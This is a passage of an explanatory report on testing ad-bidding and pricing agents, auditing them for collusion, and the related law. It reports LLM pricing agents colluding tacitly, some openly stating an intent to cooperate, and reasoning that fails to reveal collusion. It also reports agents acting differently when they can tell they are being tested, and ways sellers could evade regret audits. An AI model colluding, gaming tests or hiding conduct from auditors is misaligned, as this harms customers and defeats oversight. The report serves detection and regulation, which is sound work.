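| Bazaar | Three rival sellers' prices | Rivals' products and pricing rules, customers' tastes |

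AuctionNet is a public dataset of ad auctions, with 480,000 bidding histories from 48 advertisers. *PlatformBid* explains that AuctionNet's standard test replaces one advertiser at a time and keeps every other bid as it was in the log. *PlatformBid* uses the same data but runs all 48 advertisers' bidding programs at once. The programs are trained before the test and react to one another during it, but they do not keep learning.

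The results depend on which methods the other advertisers use. When sales were rare and all 48 advertisers used a new method called BidFlow, it had the best overall score of the nine methods tested. In another test, half of the advertisers used an older method. They averaged about 19 conversions when the other half used BidFlow, compared with 31 when the other half used an improved version of the older method.

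PlatformBid also found that when sales were rare, the programs sometimes lowered their bids together. The simulator's floor price, 80% of what each ad slot originally cost to win, limits this. A developer whose agent will work on a platform without such a floor should also test with the floor removed, or the floor will mask the problem.

A 13-day live test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, gives some idea of how well these results carry over to real use. BidFlow raised the platform's revenue by 0.30% and its measure of conversions by 0.68% compared with a heavily tuned version of the older method. In the most similar simulated market, BidFlow brought 4% more conversions than the improved older method, but its overall score was 3% lower. The simulation therefore predicted the direction of the change in conversions correctly, but not its size.

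Bazaar tests whether a language model can set prices when rivals adapt and customers change their minds. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one language model competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers. Each round, every seller offers each customer a product and a price, and the customer picks the offer with the greatest value after subtracting the price. After winning a customer, a rival raises its profit margin for that customer by 50 cents to $1.50. After losing one, it cuts the margin by 25 to 75 cents, but never below $1.

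Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers swap their preferences for two product features without warning. The other half keep theirs and serve as a control group. Models that had improved quickly before the swap often adapted badly. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gained 46 and 40 percentage points in win rate, but with the customers who changed, each ended about 19 points below its earlier peak, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its own. The models that failed to recover had usually detected their losses within a few rounds, but then stuck to a single new explanation.

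Ahmed and colleagues also calculate the most profit the model could have earned against its rivals' actual offers. If it could have earned $10 from a customer but won with a price that earned $4, it lost $6 by charging too little. If the customer chose a rival, it lost the whole $10. Even the best model earned only 32% of the possible profit. Developers can use the split between these two kinds of loss to decide what to fix, because charging too little and losing customers need different corrections.

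None of these simulators includes a platform that learns from the agent. Developers have to add one, even if it is only a simple model that retrains on simulated clicks.

### A test plan for the shoe shop's agent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of actions in an isolated environment, then slowly making the environment more realistic. Their framework, prepared for the Australian government, covers agents that cross organizational boundaries. The plan below applies this approach to an agent that buys ads for the shoe shop. The agent aims for 20 sales a day at $25 each, on a budget of $500. Every evening, it raises its bid by 3 cents for each sale below the target or lowers it by 3 cents for each sale above. In a simulator fitted to the shop's past campaigns, bidding 10 cents more brings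 two more sales a day. All the numbers here and in the plan are invented.

| Step | What the developers do | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run two groups of identical copies | The groups' average cost per sale differs by less than $1 |
| 2 | Force small changes in the bid | Less than a quarter of the effect on sales is left after a week |
| 3 | Change the platform's speed, delay and objective | Errors shrink by at least 10% a day on average, and the average cost per sale is at most $30 |
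| 4 | Add unfamiliar rivals, copies of the agent and a sudden change in demand | The cost per sale averages at most $30, or returns there within two weeks of the change |
| 5 | Raise the share of similar agents | It still meets the limits from step 3 at twice the expected share |
| 6 | Release it to part of the market | All limits work, and after 200 sales in each group its cost per sale is less than 20% above the control group's |

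The developers should set these criteria before the first run so they can't adjust them to suit the results. They should also test the exact version they plan to release. In Bazaar, GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning turned off and $1,936 with high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.7 earned less than Opus 4.6, so switching to a newer model is a reason to repeat the tests.

### Measuring noise and forcing small changes

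Two identical agents can get different results by chance. Suppose the average cost per sale varies between runs with a standard deviation of $2. With 32 runs of each agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 2 × √(2/32), or 50 cents. A difference of more than $1 is therefore unlikely to be chance, and may mean that one run's memory is affecting the next.

The developers can then use the same comparison to check whether the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest changing only one statement in the prompt, such as one saying whether the system is live or under evaluation. If the agent's results change by more than the noise, the simulated tests may not predict its behavior after release.

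In the second step, the developers copy a running simulation and raise the bid by 10 cents in the copy, as in the paired deviation test on language-model sellers. The copy makes 2 more sales than the original on the first day, 0.8 more on the second and 0.32 more on the third. The loop gain is 0.4, so the agent passes easily. They repeat the test with price cuts and larger changes because the response to these may differ.

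This test measures the agent and the platform together, without access to either one's code. If the simulated platform learns from the extra clicks, the difference in sales may shrink more slowly. If the difference never disappears, the forced change has moved the two systems into a different stable state.

### Changing the simulated platform

A real platform may respond more strongly than the simulated one, or report sales later. The table shows how much of an error remains on average after each day, for the original agent and for a slower version that changes its bid by only 1 cent per sale.

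| Extra sales for 10 cents more | Delay in sales reports | Error left, 3-cent agent | Error left, 1-cent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70% | 90% |
| 1 | Two days | 81% | 87% |
| 2 | None | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Two days | 99% | 72% |
| 4 | None | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | Two days | 121% | 88% |

The 3-cent agent does best on the most responsive platform when reports arrive on time, but with a two-day delay its errors there grow by 21% a day. The 1-cent agent passes in all six cases. The developers have changed the agent, so they repeat the first two steps. After a week, 21% of the effect of a forced change remains, just below the limit.

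The developers then change the platform's objective. A platform that maximizes clicks may show the ad to people who click a lot but rarely buy. The agent falls short of its sales target, raises its bid and buys more of those clicks. If its cost per sale reaches, say, $41, the developers add a rule that lowers the bid whenever the cost per sale over the past week exceeds $30.

Tests should include faults, such as late or contradictory reports. For example, an agent might read a missing sales report as zero sales and raise its bid by 20 cents without good reason. It should keep its bid unchanged until the report arrives.

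### Adding rivals and copies

An agent trained against only a few rivals may do badly against others, just as simulated sellers lost most of their extra profit when researchers paired them with sellers they had not faced before. The shoe shop's developers therefore test their agent against several kinds of bidding software, and hold some kinds back until the final test so that they cannot tune the agent to beat them.

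Copies of the agent can also drive up each other's bids. Suppose two shops use the same agent, and their shared audience can produce only 30 sales a day. Each agent has a target of 20 sales but gets 15, so both raise their bids by 5 cents every evening. They would keep doing this indefinitely without the rule that lowers bids when sales cost too much.

The developers also borrow Bazaar's sudden change in demand. Halfway through a run, half of the simulated customers start wanting boots instead of running shoes. The cost per sale jumps to $38. The agent passes if it finds the right ads for those customers and brings the cost back to $30 within two weeks.

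Testing one or two copies of an agent is not enough if many advertisers might use it. In PlatformBid's markets with frequent sales, advertisers averaged 348 conversions when they all used the older method. When half switched to a method called GAVE, those who switched averaged 356 and the rest averaged 304. When everyone used GAVE, the average was 335, and conversions cost 14% more than the advertisers' targets. A trial with half of the advertisers would have made GAVE look like an improvement, even though advertisers did worse when they all used it. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

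Suppose the shoe shop bought its agent from a company that expects 20% of advertisers to use the agent within a year. The company tests what happens when 5%, 20%, 40% and 100% of advertisers use it. The agent passes at 40% but fails at 100%, because every copy reads its sales report at midnight and changes its bid at the same time. Spreading these changes over the day may help. The company should also repeat the test as adoption grows, and for smaller audiences, because the safe number of agents depends on the size of the market, as it did in the simulated stock-market crashes.

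### A limited live release

For the live release, the shop randomly assigns the agent to 20 of its 40 cities and keeps its old method in the other 20. It compares all sales in the two groups, which avoids divergent delivery. The groups may not be fully separate, since the platform can still learn from both. Kuaishou avoided some of this overlap by running its two methods in isolated environments, each with a third of its traffic, but an individual advertiser can't divide a platform this way.

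In the first week, the agent may spend only $50 a day. At $25 a sale, that should bring about 14 sales, too few to judge its performance. This stage checks that the spending cap, reports and automatic stops work. One stop might halt the agent if a week's spending of $350 brings seven sales or fewer, a cost of at least $50 a sale. A working agent would trigger this stop by chance in about 3% of weeks. A limit of $30 a sale would stop a working agent much more often.

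The shop then spends $250 a day in each group for 20 days. Each group should make about 200 sales. The standard error of the difference in cost per sale is roughly √(2/200), or 10%, so a difference of 20% should be fairly clear. The shop also raises the bid on randomly chosen days and compares the response in clicks with the simulations. It uses clicks because ten sales a day are too few to show the effect of a small change. If the response is outside the range the developers tested, the agent goes back to step 3.

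The caps and stops should run outside the agent, like the safeguards that worked in the simulated trading crashes. Reid and colleagues suggest tiered circuit breakers for shared resources, and the shop can use the same idea. For a small problem, the breaker might limit how often the agent can change its bid. For a larger one, it might restore the last bid that worked, and for a serious one, it would stop spending.

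The shop should keep a few cities on the old method even after a successful release. If costs later rise in every city, the platform or the market has probably changed. If they rise only where the agent is running, the agent is the more likely cause.

### Testing for a platform that nobody outside can inspect

Passing the simulated steps proves little if the simulator is wrong about the platform, and the shop cannot check the simulator against the platform's code. Fitting the simulator to past campaigns does not solve this. Suppose the shop has never changed its bid by more than 5 cents. In one simulator, larger changes have proportionally larger effects. In another, any change above 10 cents restarts the platform's learning and halves sales for a week. Both fit the shop's history equally well, but an agent that makes large changes might pass in one and fail in the other.

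Developers can require the agent to pass on both. Reid and colleagues recommend testing against a range of plausible agents when the real ones are unknown, but warn that the tests are only as useful as the developers' assumptions. The tests also can't cover a response that nobody thought of. A wide range makes the agent more cautious, so it corrects errors more slowly. If 10 cents buys only one extra sale and there is no delay, the 3-cent agent halves an error in about two days, while the 1-cent agent needs almost a week. Measurements from the live release can narrow the range and may allow a faster agent, at least until the platform's next update.

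Without a shared test environment, each company can test its agent only against its own guesses about how the other systems behave. A platform could make these tests more realistic by running a copy of its algorithm for outside agents to test against. No single participant can test a system shared by several organizations, a problem Reid and colleagues call the "joint evaluation gap." They propose that the rules of a shared platform require joint tests, and that participants get access to a common test environment and its results.

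This proposal does not fit ad platforms perfectly, because the framework treats a platform's own agents like any other participants. An ad platform also makes the rules, holds everyone's data and would probably run the tests. It could use the tests to work out how much each advertiser will pay. Banning the use of test data to set prices would reduce this risk, as would having an independent operator run the tests.

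Platforms also have reason to limit testing, because unlimited tests would help advertisers find ways to game the delivery algorithm. Reid and colleagues want the exact triggers of circuit breakers kept hidden for the same reason. A test environment could limit the number of runs and report only outcomes, but advertisers would then learn less about rare failures.

### Existing rules for trading systems

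EU Delegated Regulation 2017/584 already requires trading venues to give their members test environments that reproduce the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing such conditions.

A related regulation, 2017/589, requires firms that use the algorithms to test them before release and after major changes, in an environment separate from live trading. When firms deploy the algorithms, they must set limits on orders, positions and the number of markets. Their yearly stress tests include twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Firms also need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, though they can still lose money on trades already completed.

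These rules match much of the shoe shop's plan, but they do not specifically require firms to test with copies of their rivals' algorithms or with a rising share of similar agents. An exchange is also easier to simulate than an ad platform because its matching rule is public.

The Bank of England is studying how large numbers of agents behave together. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports on a letter to Parliament from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The Bank rejected lawmakers' description of its approach as "wait-and-see" and said its tests would focus on herding that could make selloffs worse. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes the letter's plan to include a wide range of AI outcomes in the Bank's broader stress testing.

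*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given in June, described experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also proposed investigating market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A single firm's kill function would not be enough if hundreds of firms were selling for the same reason. Breeden considered it unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes, but noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

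The Bank of England's public warnings have continued since then. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported that its governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation. In October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, 2026). Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

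Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised similar concerns two years earlier. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall called for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if their algorithms went wrong. In November, Hall issued a new warning that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

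Regulators would also have to test any market-wide circuit breaker. They would need to check that it triggers early enough, since the existing trading pause never started in the simulated crashes caused by a fake headline. They would also need to check what happens when trading resumes, because agents that still treat the same false story as true may all place sell orders again.

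## Auditing agents for collusion, and what the law requires

Two shops that agree to charge $6 instead of $4 are breaking competition law in most countries. If their pricing agents settle at $6 on their own, customers pay just as much, but the shops may have done nothing illegal.

The difference comes from the law's focus on agreements. US courts once found illegal collusion even where companies had not communicated, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that more recent rulings require an express agreement. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high simply by recognizing their shared interest, as "not in itself unlawful". Courts may still infer a conspiracy from parallel prices if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

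Judges had practical reasons for this. A company that expects its rivals to match any price cut may keep its price high without coordinating with anyone, and a court would struggle to tell this from tacit collusion. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave another reason in 1988, writing that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", because a court can hardly order a company to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

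Pricing agents that learn to coordinate leave no emails or meetings to use as evidence. But pricing software can keep a complete record of its decisions, and its owner can program it to follow a rule that no manager could follow reliably.

### Regret as a sign of collusion

Hartline and colleagues propose such a rule, under which a seller is not colluding if its calibrated regret is low. A colluding seller passes up profitable price cuts because it expects to earn more if prices stay high. Calibrated regret treats rivals' prices as fixed, so it counts each missed cut as a loss. In effect, the rule requires software to set prices without regard to rivals' reactions, something Breyer thought a court could not order.

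A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. If every seller meets it, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another.

Suppose an item costs a seller $4, and the seller can charge $8, $9 or $10. Over 100 periods, it charges $10 in the 60 busy ones and $8 in the 40 quiet ones. The table shows how much it would sell and earn at each price if its rivals' prices stayed the same.

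| | At $8 | At $9 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy period: units sold | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Busy period: profit | $12 | $15 | $12 |
| Quiet period: units sold | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Quiet period: profit | $24 | $15 | $6 |

In each of the 60 periods when the seller charged $10, it would have earned $3 more at $9, for a total of $180. In the quiet periods, when it charged $8, no other price would have earned more. Its calibrated regret is therefore $180 divided by 100 periods, or $1.80 per period.

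The seller's ordinary regret is zero, because it earned $1,680 in total and no single price would have earned more over all 100 periods. A seller could therefore use its knowledge of demand to hide a collusive price from a test of ordinary regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that this weaker test can fail even when sellers have no special knowledge of demand. One seller can lead a typical low-regret learner to high prices while both keep their ordinary regret low.

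The calibrated standard still allows sellers to raise prices at the same time for good reasons. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and each can charge more then without colluding.

### What the seller records and how the test decides

An auditor would not have the full table, because a seller observes sales only at the price it charged. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the seller to record, in every round, the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it posted and the amount it sold.

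The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate sales at other prices. Suppose the algorithm charges $9 in 5% of busy periods and sells 3 units each time. The auditor counts each of those periods as 3/0.05 = 60 units and every other busy period as zero, which gives the correct average of 3. The estimate is noisier for prices the algorithm charges less often.

The auditor does not need to see the seller's code or know its exact costs. The test works in four steps:

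1. Estimate the seller's calibrated regret for every cost in a plausible range.
2. Take the lowest of these estimates, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
3. Add a margin of error, which is larger when there are few data or when the algorithm rarely tries some prices.
4. Pass the seller if the total is no more than twice the target regret.

A seller that keeps too few data will fail because of the margin of error, so the burden of proof is on the seller.

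The original audit worked only if every price had some chance of appearing in every round. An algorithm can meet this condition by picking a random price in a small share of rounds, at some cost in profit. The refined audit drops the requirement, since a shop may have harmless reasons to charge $2.99 and never $3.00. The auditor instead assumes that the seller would sell as much at an unused price as at the next lower price its algorithm uses. If the seller in the example never tried $9, the auditor would assume it could sell 6 units at that price in a quiet period, when the true figure is 3. The result is called pessimistic regret because it is the highest regret consistent with the data.

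Both versions need an enormous amount of data for a guaranteed result. The number of rounds that is sufficient is

ln(2*k*²/*α*) × 2(*kP*/*r*)² × (1/*π* + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest price, *r* is the target regret, *α* is the accepted chance of error and *π* is the lowest probability with which any price is used. With ten prices, each used at least 1% of the time, a target regret of 10% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds. A website that drew a separate price for each of a million visitors a day would need more than four years to run that many. The formula is a worst-case bound, so the test may be reliable much sooner, but for now it suits large online markets better than small shops.

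### Sellers that pass or fail for the wrong reasons

A seller can pass or fail the audit depending on the cost it claims. If the seller in the example persuaded the auditor that each item costs $7 instead of $4, its profit in a busy period would be $6 whether it charged $9 or $10. In a quiet period, its profit would be $6 whether it charged $8 or $9. No other price would have earned more, so its calibrated regret would be zero.

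*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that this can happen without lying. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, the audit would catch this seller only if the regulator could rule out the 0.30 cost.

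Requiring pricing software to log the cost its owner enters would solve this case, because the simulated algorithm had the correct figure. The requirement would not stop an owner from entering a false cost. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, which is unrealistic for a petrol station.

Some sellers could fail an audit without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this for shops whose software prices poorly, because good algorithms are widely available. The slow shop is a harder case. It raised its price because it knew its faster rival would follow. If the rival's new price had stayed fixed, the slow shop could have earned about 14 cents more per round by charging less. A very strict audit would forbid this strategy, even though it involves no punishment or agreement.

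Auditing sellers may also miss the platform's part in high prices. If the revenue-maximizing recommender would hide a hotel that cut its price, the hotel has no regret about keeping its price high. It could then pass the audit while the recommender kept prices high for everyone.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that auditing one agent at a time can also miss dependence between agents. For regret audits, their argument holds only under certain conditions.

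### What written reasoning can prove

Language models that write out their reasoning seem to offer simpler evidence, because an investigator could read why an agent chose its price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasoning of nine models with their prices in markets where two or three sellers ran on the same model. Customers followed a fixed formula, and no platform was learning.

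Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the most extra profit. On a scale from 0 (Nash profit) to 1 (monopoly profit), it scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. It openly stated its intent to cooperate in its reasoning, but its account of what influenced its prices was relatively poor. GPT-5's account was the most accurate of the nine models, yet the model still scored 0.56 with two sellers and 0.27 with three.

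Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the accuracy of a model's reasoning and its extra profit, but with only nine models, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. GPT-5's case alone shows that accurate reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. Records of a model's reasoning can still give investigators useful leads, since Sonnet's reasoning would have raised suspicion.

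Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, altered the internal activations of a small DeepSeek model while it reasoned about prices. Its extra profit ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 on the same scale, depending on the direction and strength of the change, but another model's estimate of the probability of collusion, based on reading the reasoning, stayed between 32% and 34%. The researchers created this mismatch on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

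### Certifying agents by their behavior

Riemer and colleagues conclude that companies should have to certify reasoning agents before letting them make market decisions. They do not design a full certification test, but they set out what it should require:

- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so developers cannot train a model to pass.
- Examiners judge the agent by its prices and profits, not by its stated intentions.
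- The agent faces copies of itself and a range of other sellers, including known colluders.
- The certificate covers a fixed prompt and becomes void if the owner changes the prompt or retrains the model.

They also want certified agents to price close to the Nash level, because an agent can earn low profits while charging high prices. In their market, where the Nash price is $1.47, the DeepSeek model charged an average of $1.67 when told to maximize profit. When the prompt also told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose to $1.90 and its extra profit fell from 0.44 to 0.19, which left both customers and sellers worse off.

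This result is weak evidence of a hidden tendency to collude, since a seller that raises its price and loses money may just be pricing badly. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction. The proposal to assume that all reasoning agents will collude also goes beyond the evidence, because Tran and Yu found that two OpenAI models stayed close to the Nash price.

Riemer and colleagues address the objection that simulated markets are too simple to predict real ones. They argue that real markets have predictable seasons and familiar competitors, which help sellers coordinate. But real markets can also have many sellers with different data and goals, and Keppo and colleagues found that these differences lowered prices.

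They have a stronger answer to the objection that people may legally do the same thing. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to do and hard for courts to prove, not because it is harmless. If agents can coordinate easily and reliably, that reason becomes much weaker.

The most important disagreement is over when to check agents. Riemer and colleagues argue that enforcement after release depends on finding a visible violation, which learned coordination may not produce. Hartline and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot cover every situation an algorithm will meet, and that a developer could hide collusion from the examiners, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Riemer and colleagues also take the risk of hidden collusion seriously, and suggest examining a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test.

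A regulator could use both methods, because they have different weaknesses. Certification can happen before customers overpay, but it depends on a simulated market. A regret audit uses real sales, but customers may have overpaid for years before there are enough data. Certification would also be expensive for companies that often change their prompts, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that exempting even small changes in wording would be risky.

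### Making high prices less profitable

Regulators could also try to change what an agent gains from high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tests three measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The table shows the results when the prompt told sellers not to undermine profitability.

| Measure | Average price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
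| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The expected damages grow with the amount a seller has overcharged. If it has overcharged customers by $1,000 in total and has a 2% chance of being caught that round, it loses $20 from that round's profit. The chance of detection rises with the market price. A fixed fine would give a cartel less reason to lower its price slightly, because a smaller overcharge would not reduce the fine. The sellers in the experiment saw only their reduced profits, not the formula.

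This measure would be difficult to copy in a real market. The formula requires the Nash price, which a regulator would have to estimate, and it deducts money every round, whereas real damages often come years later, after a court case. By then, an agent that learns from recent profits may no longer link the damages to the prices that led to them.

How the deductions are calculated may matter more than their size. Riemer and colleagues had a language model act as a warden that could fine the sellers, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. The fines were usually a few percent of profit, and the expected damages were also under 5% towards the end of the sessions. The results may differ because the damages followed prices more consistently than the warden's fines did, but the two experiments also used different models.

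The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it added ordinary competition. The −0.37 accounts for this by using a lower Nash price, so the two original sellers were charging below the Nash price even for a three-seller market. That is not obviously a good outcome, because prices that stay too low may drive sellers out.

The warning had less effect than changing the ordinary instructions. The index was −0.17 without any regulation when the prompt mentioned the extra sales from undercutting. All these figures are rough because each averages only seven sessions with one model.

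### The law in late 2026

The UK authority's March 2026 statement separates four ways in which software can lead to coordinated prices:

| Situation | Position described by the CMA |
|---|---|
| Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal |
| Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared software provider | Can be illegal even without direct contact |
| Sellers' software reacts predictably to rivals' prices | The ban applies if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
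| AI systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it | Possible, but the statement does not say when it would be illegal |

In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement. Companies that break UK competition law can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover.

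The CMA can also use a market investigation, which may suit learned coordination better. There it can order remedies for coordination without proving that the companies reached an understanding, so it can act even when their algorithms learned to coordinate without any agreement.

The statement also advises companies to audit their pricing data and methods, test how a language model responds to different wording and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Companies should test such an instruction before relying on it, because the DeepSeek model raised its price when told not to collude. The CMA looks for cases that companies do not report by screening markets for algorithmic collusion and offering rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

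The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* on 3 September 2026. They concern dominant companies that shut out competitors, and they leave the separate rules on agreements unchanged. But they also explain how several companies can be dominant together through tacit coordination. The conditions they discuss include the companies' ability to monitor one another and a credible way to deter any of them from abandoning the coordination.

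Agents that punish price cuts might fit this description. It would be harder to apply to agents whose prices stay high without such punishment, as happened in many simulations. Holding a dominant position is not in itself illegal, so the Commission would still have to show an abuse. Excessive pricing can be an abuse, but the guidelines give detailed advice only on excluding competitors.

US cases have mostly concerned shared software and algorithms designed to raise prices. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that landlords used its software to share confidential information and align their rents. Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, said that using software "does not immunize this scheme from Sherman Act liability". The department's argument relies on the exchange of private information, so it would not cover agents that learn to coordinate from public prices.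 The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon concerns algorithms that the company allegedly used to try to get competitors to raise their prices.

Some state and local laws go further. Riemer and colleagues report that California's Assembly Bill 325 protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. This makes it easier to bring a case but does not make high prices illegal by themselves. San Francisco banned the use of algorithms to set rents. A ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure the effect on prices, but it excludes software that would make landlords compete harder.

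A regret audit would fall between these approaches, since it would allow pricing algorithms but forbid those with high regret. Lawmakers would first have to require sellers to pass the audit, because a seller that fails has not necessarily broken existing US antitrust law. Online marketplaces have a reason to use the audit sooner because, according to Hartline and colleagues, a marketplace already risks liability if it coordinates its sellers on an algorithm that it knows will produce supracompetitive prices. The marketplace could audit the algorithm's results before recommending it to more sellers.
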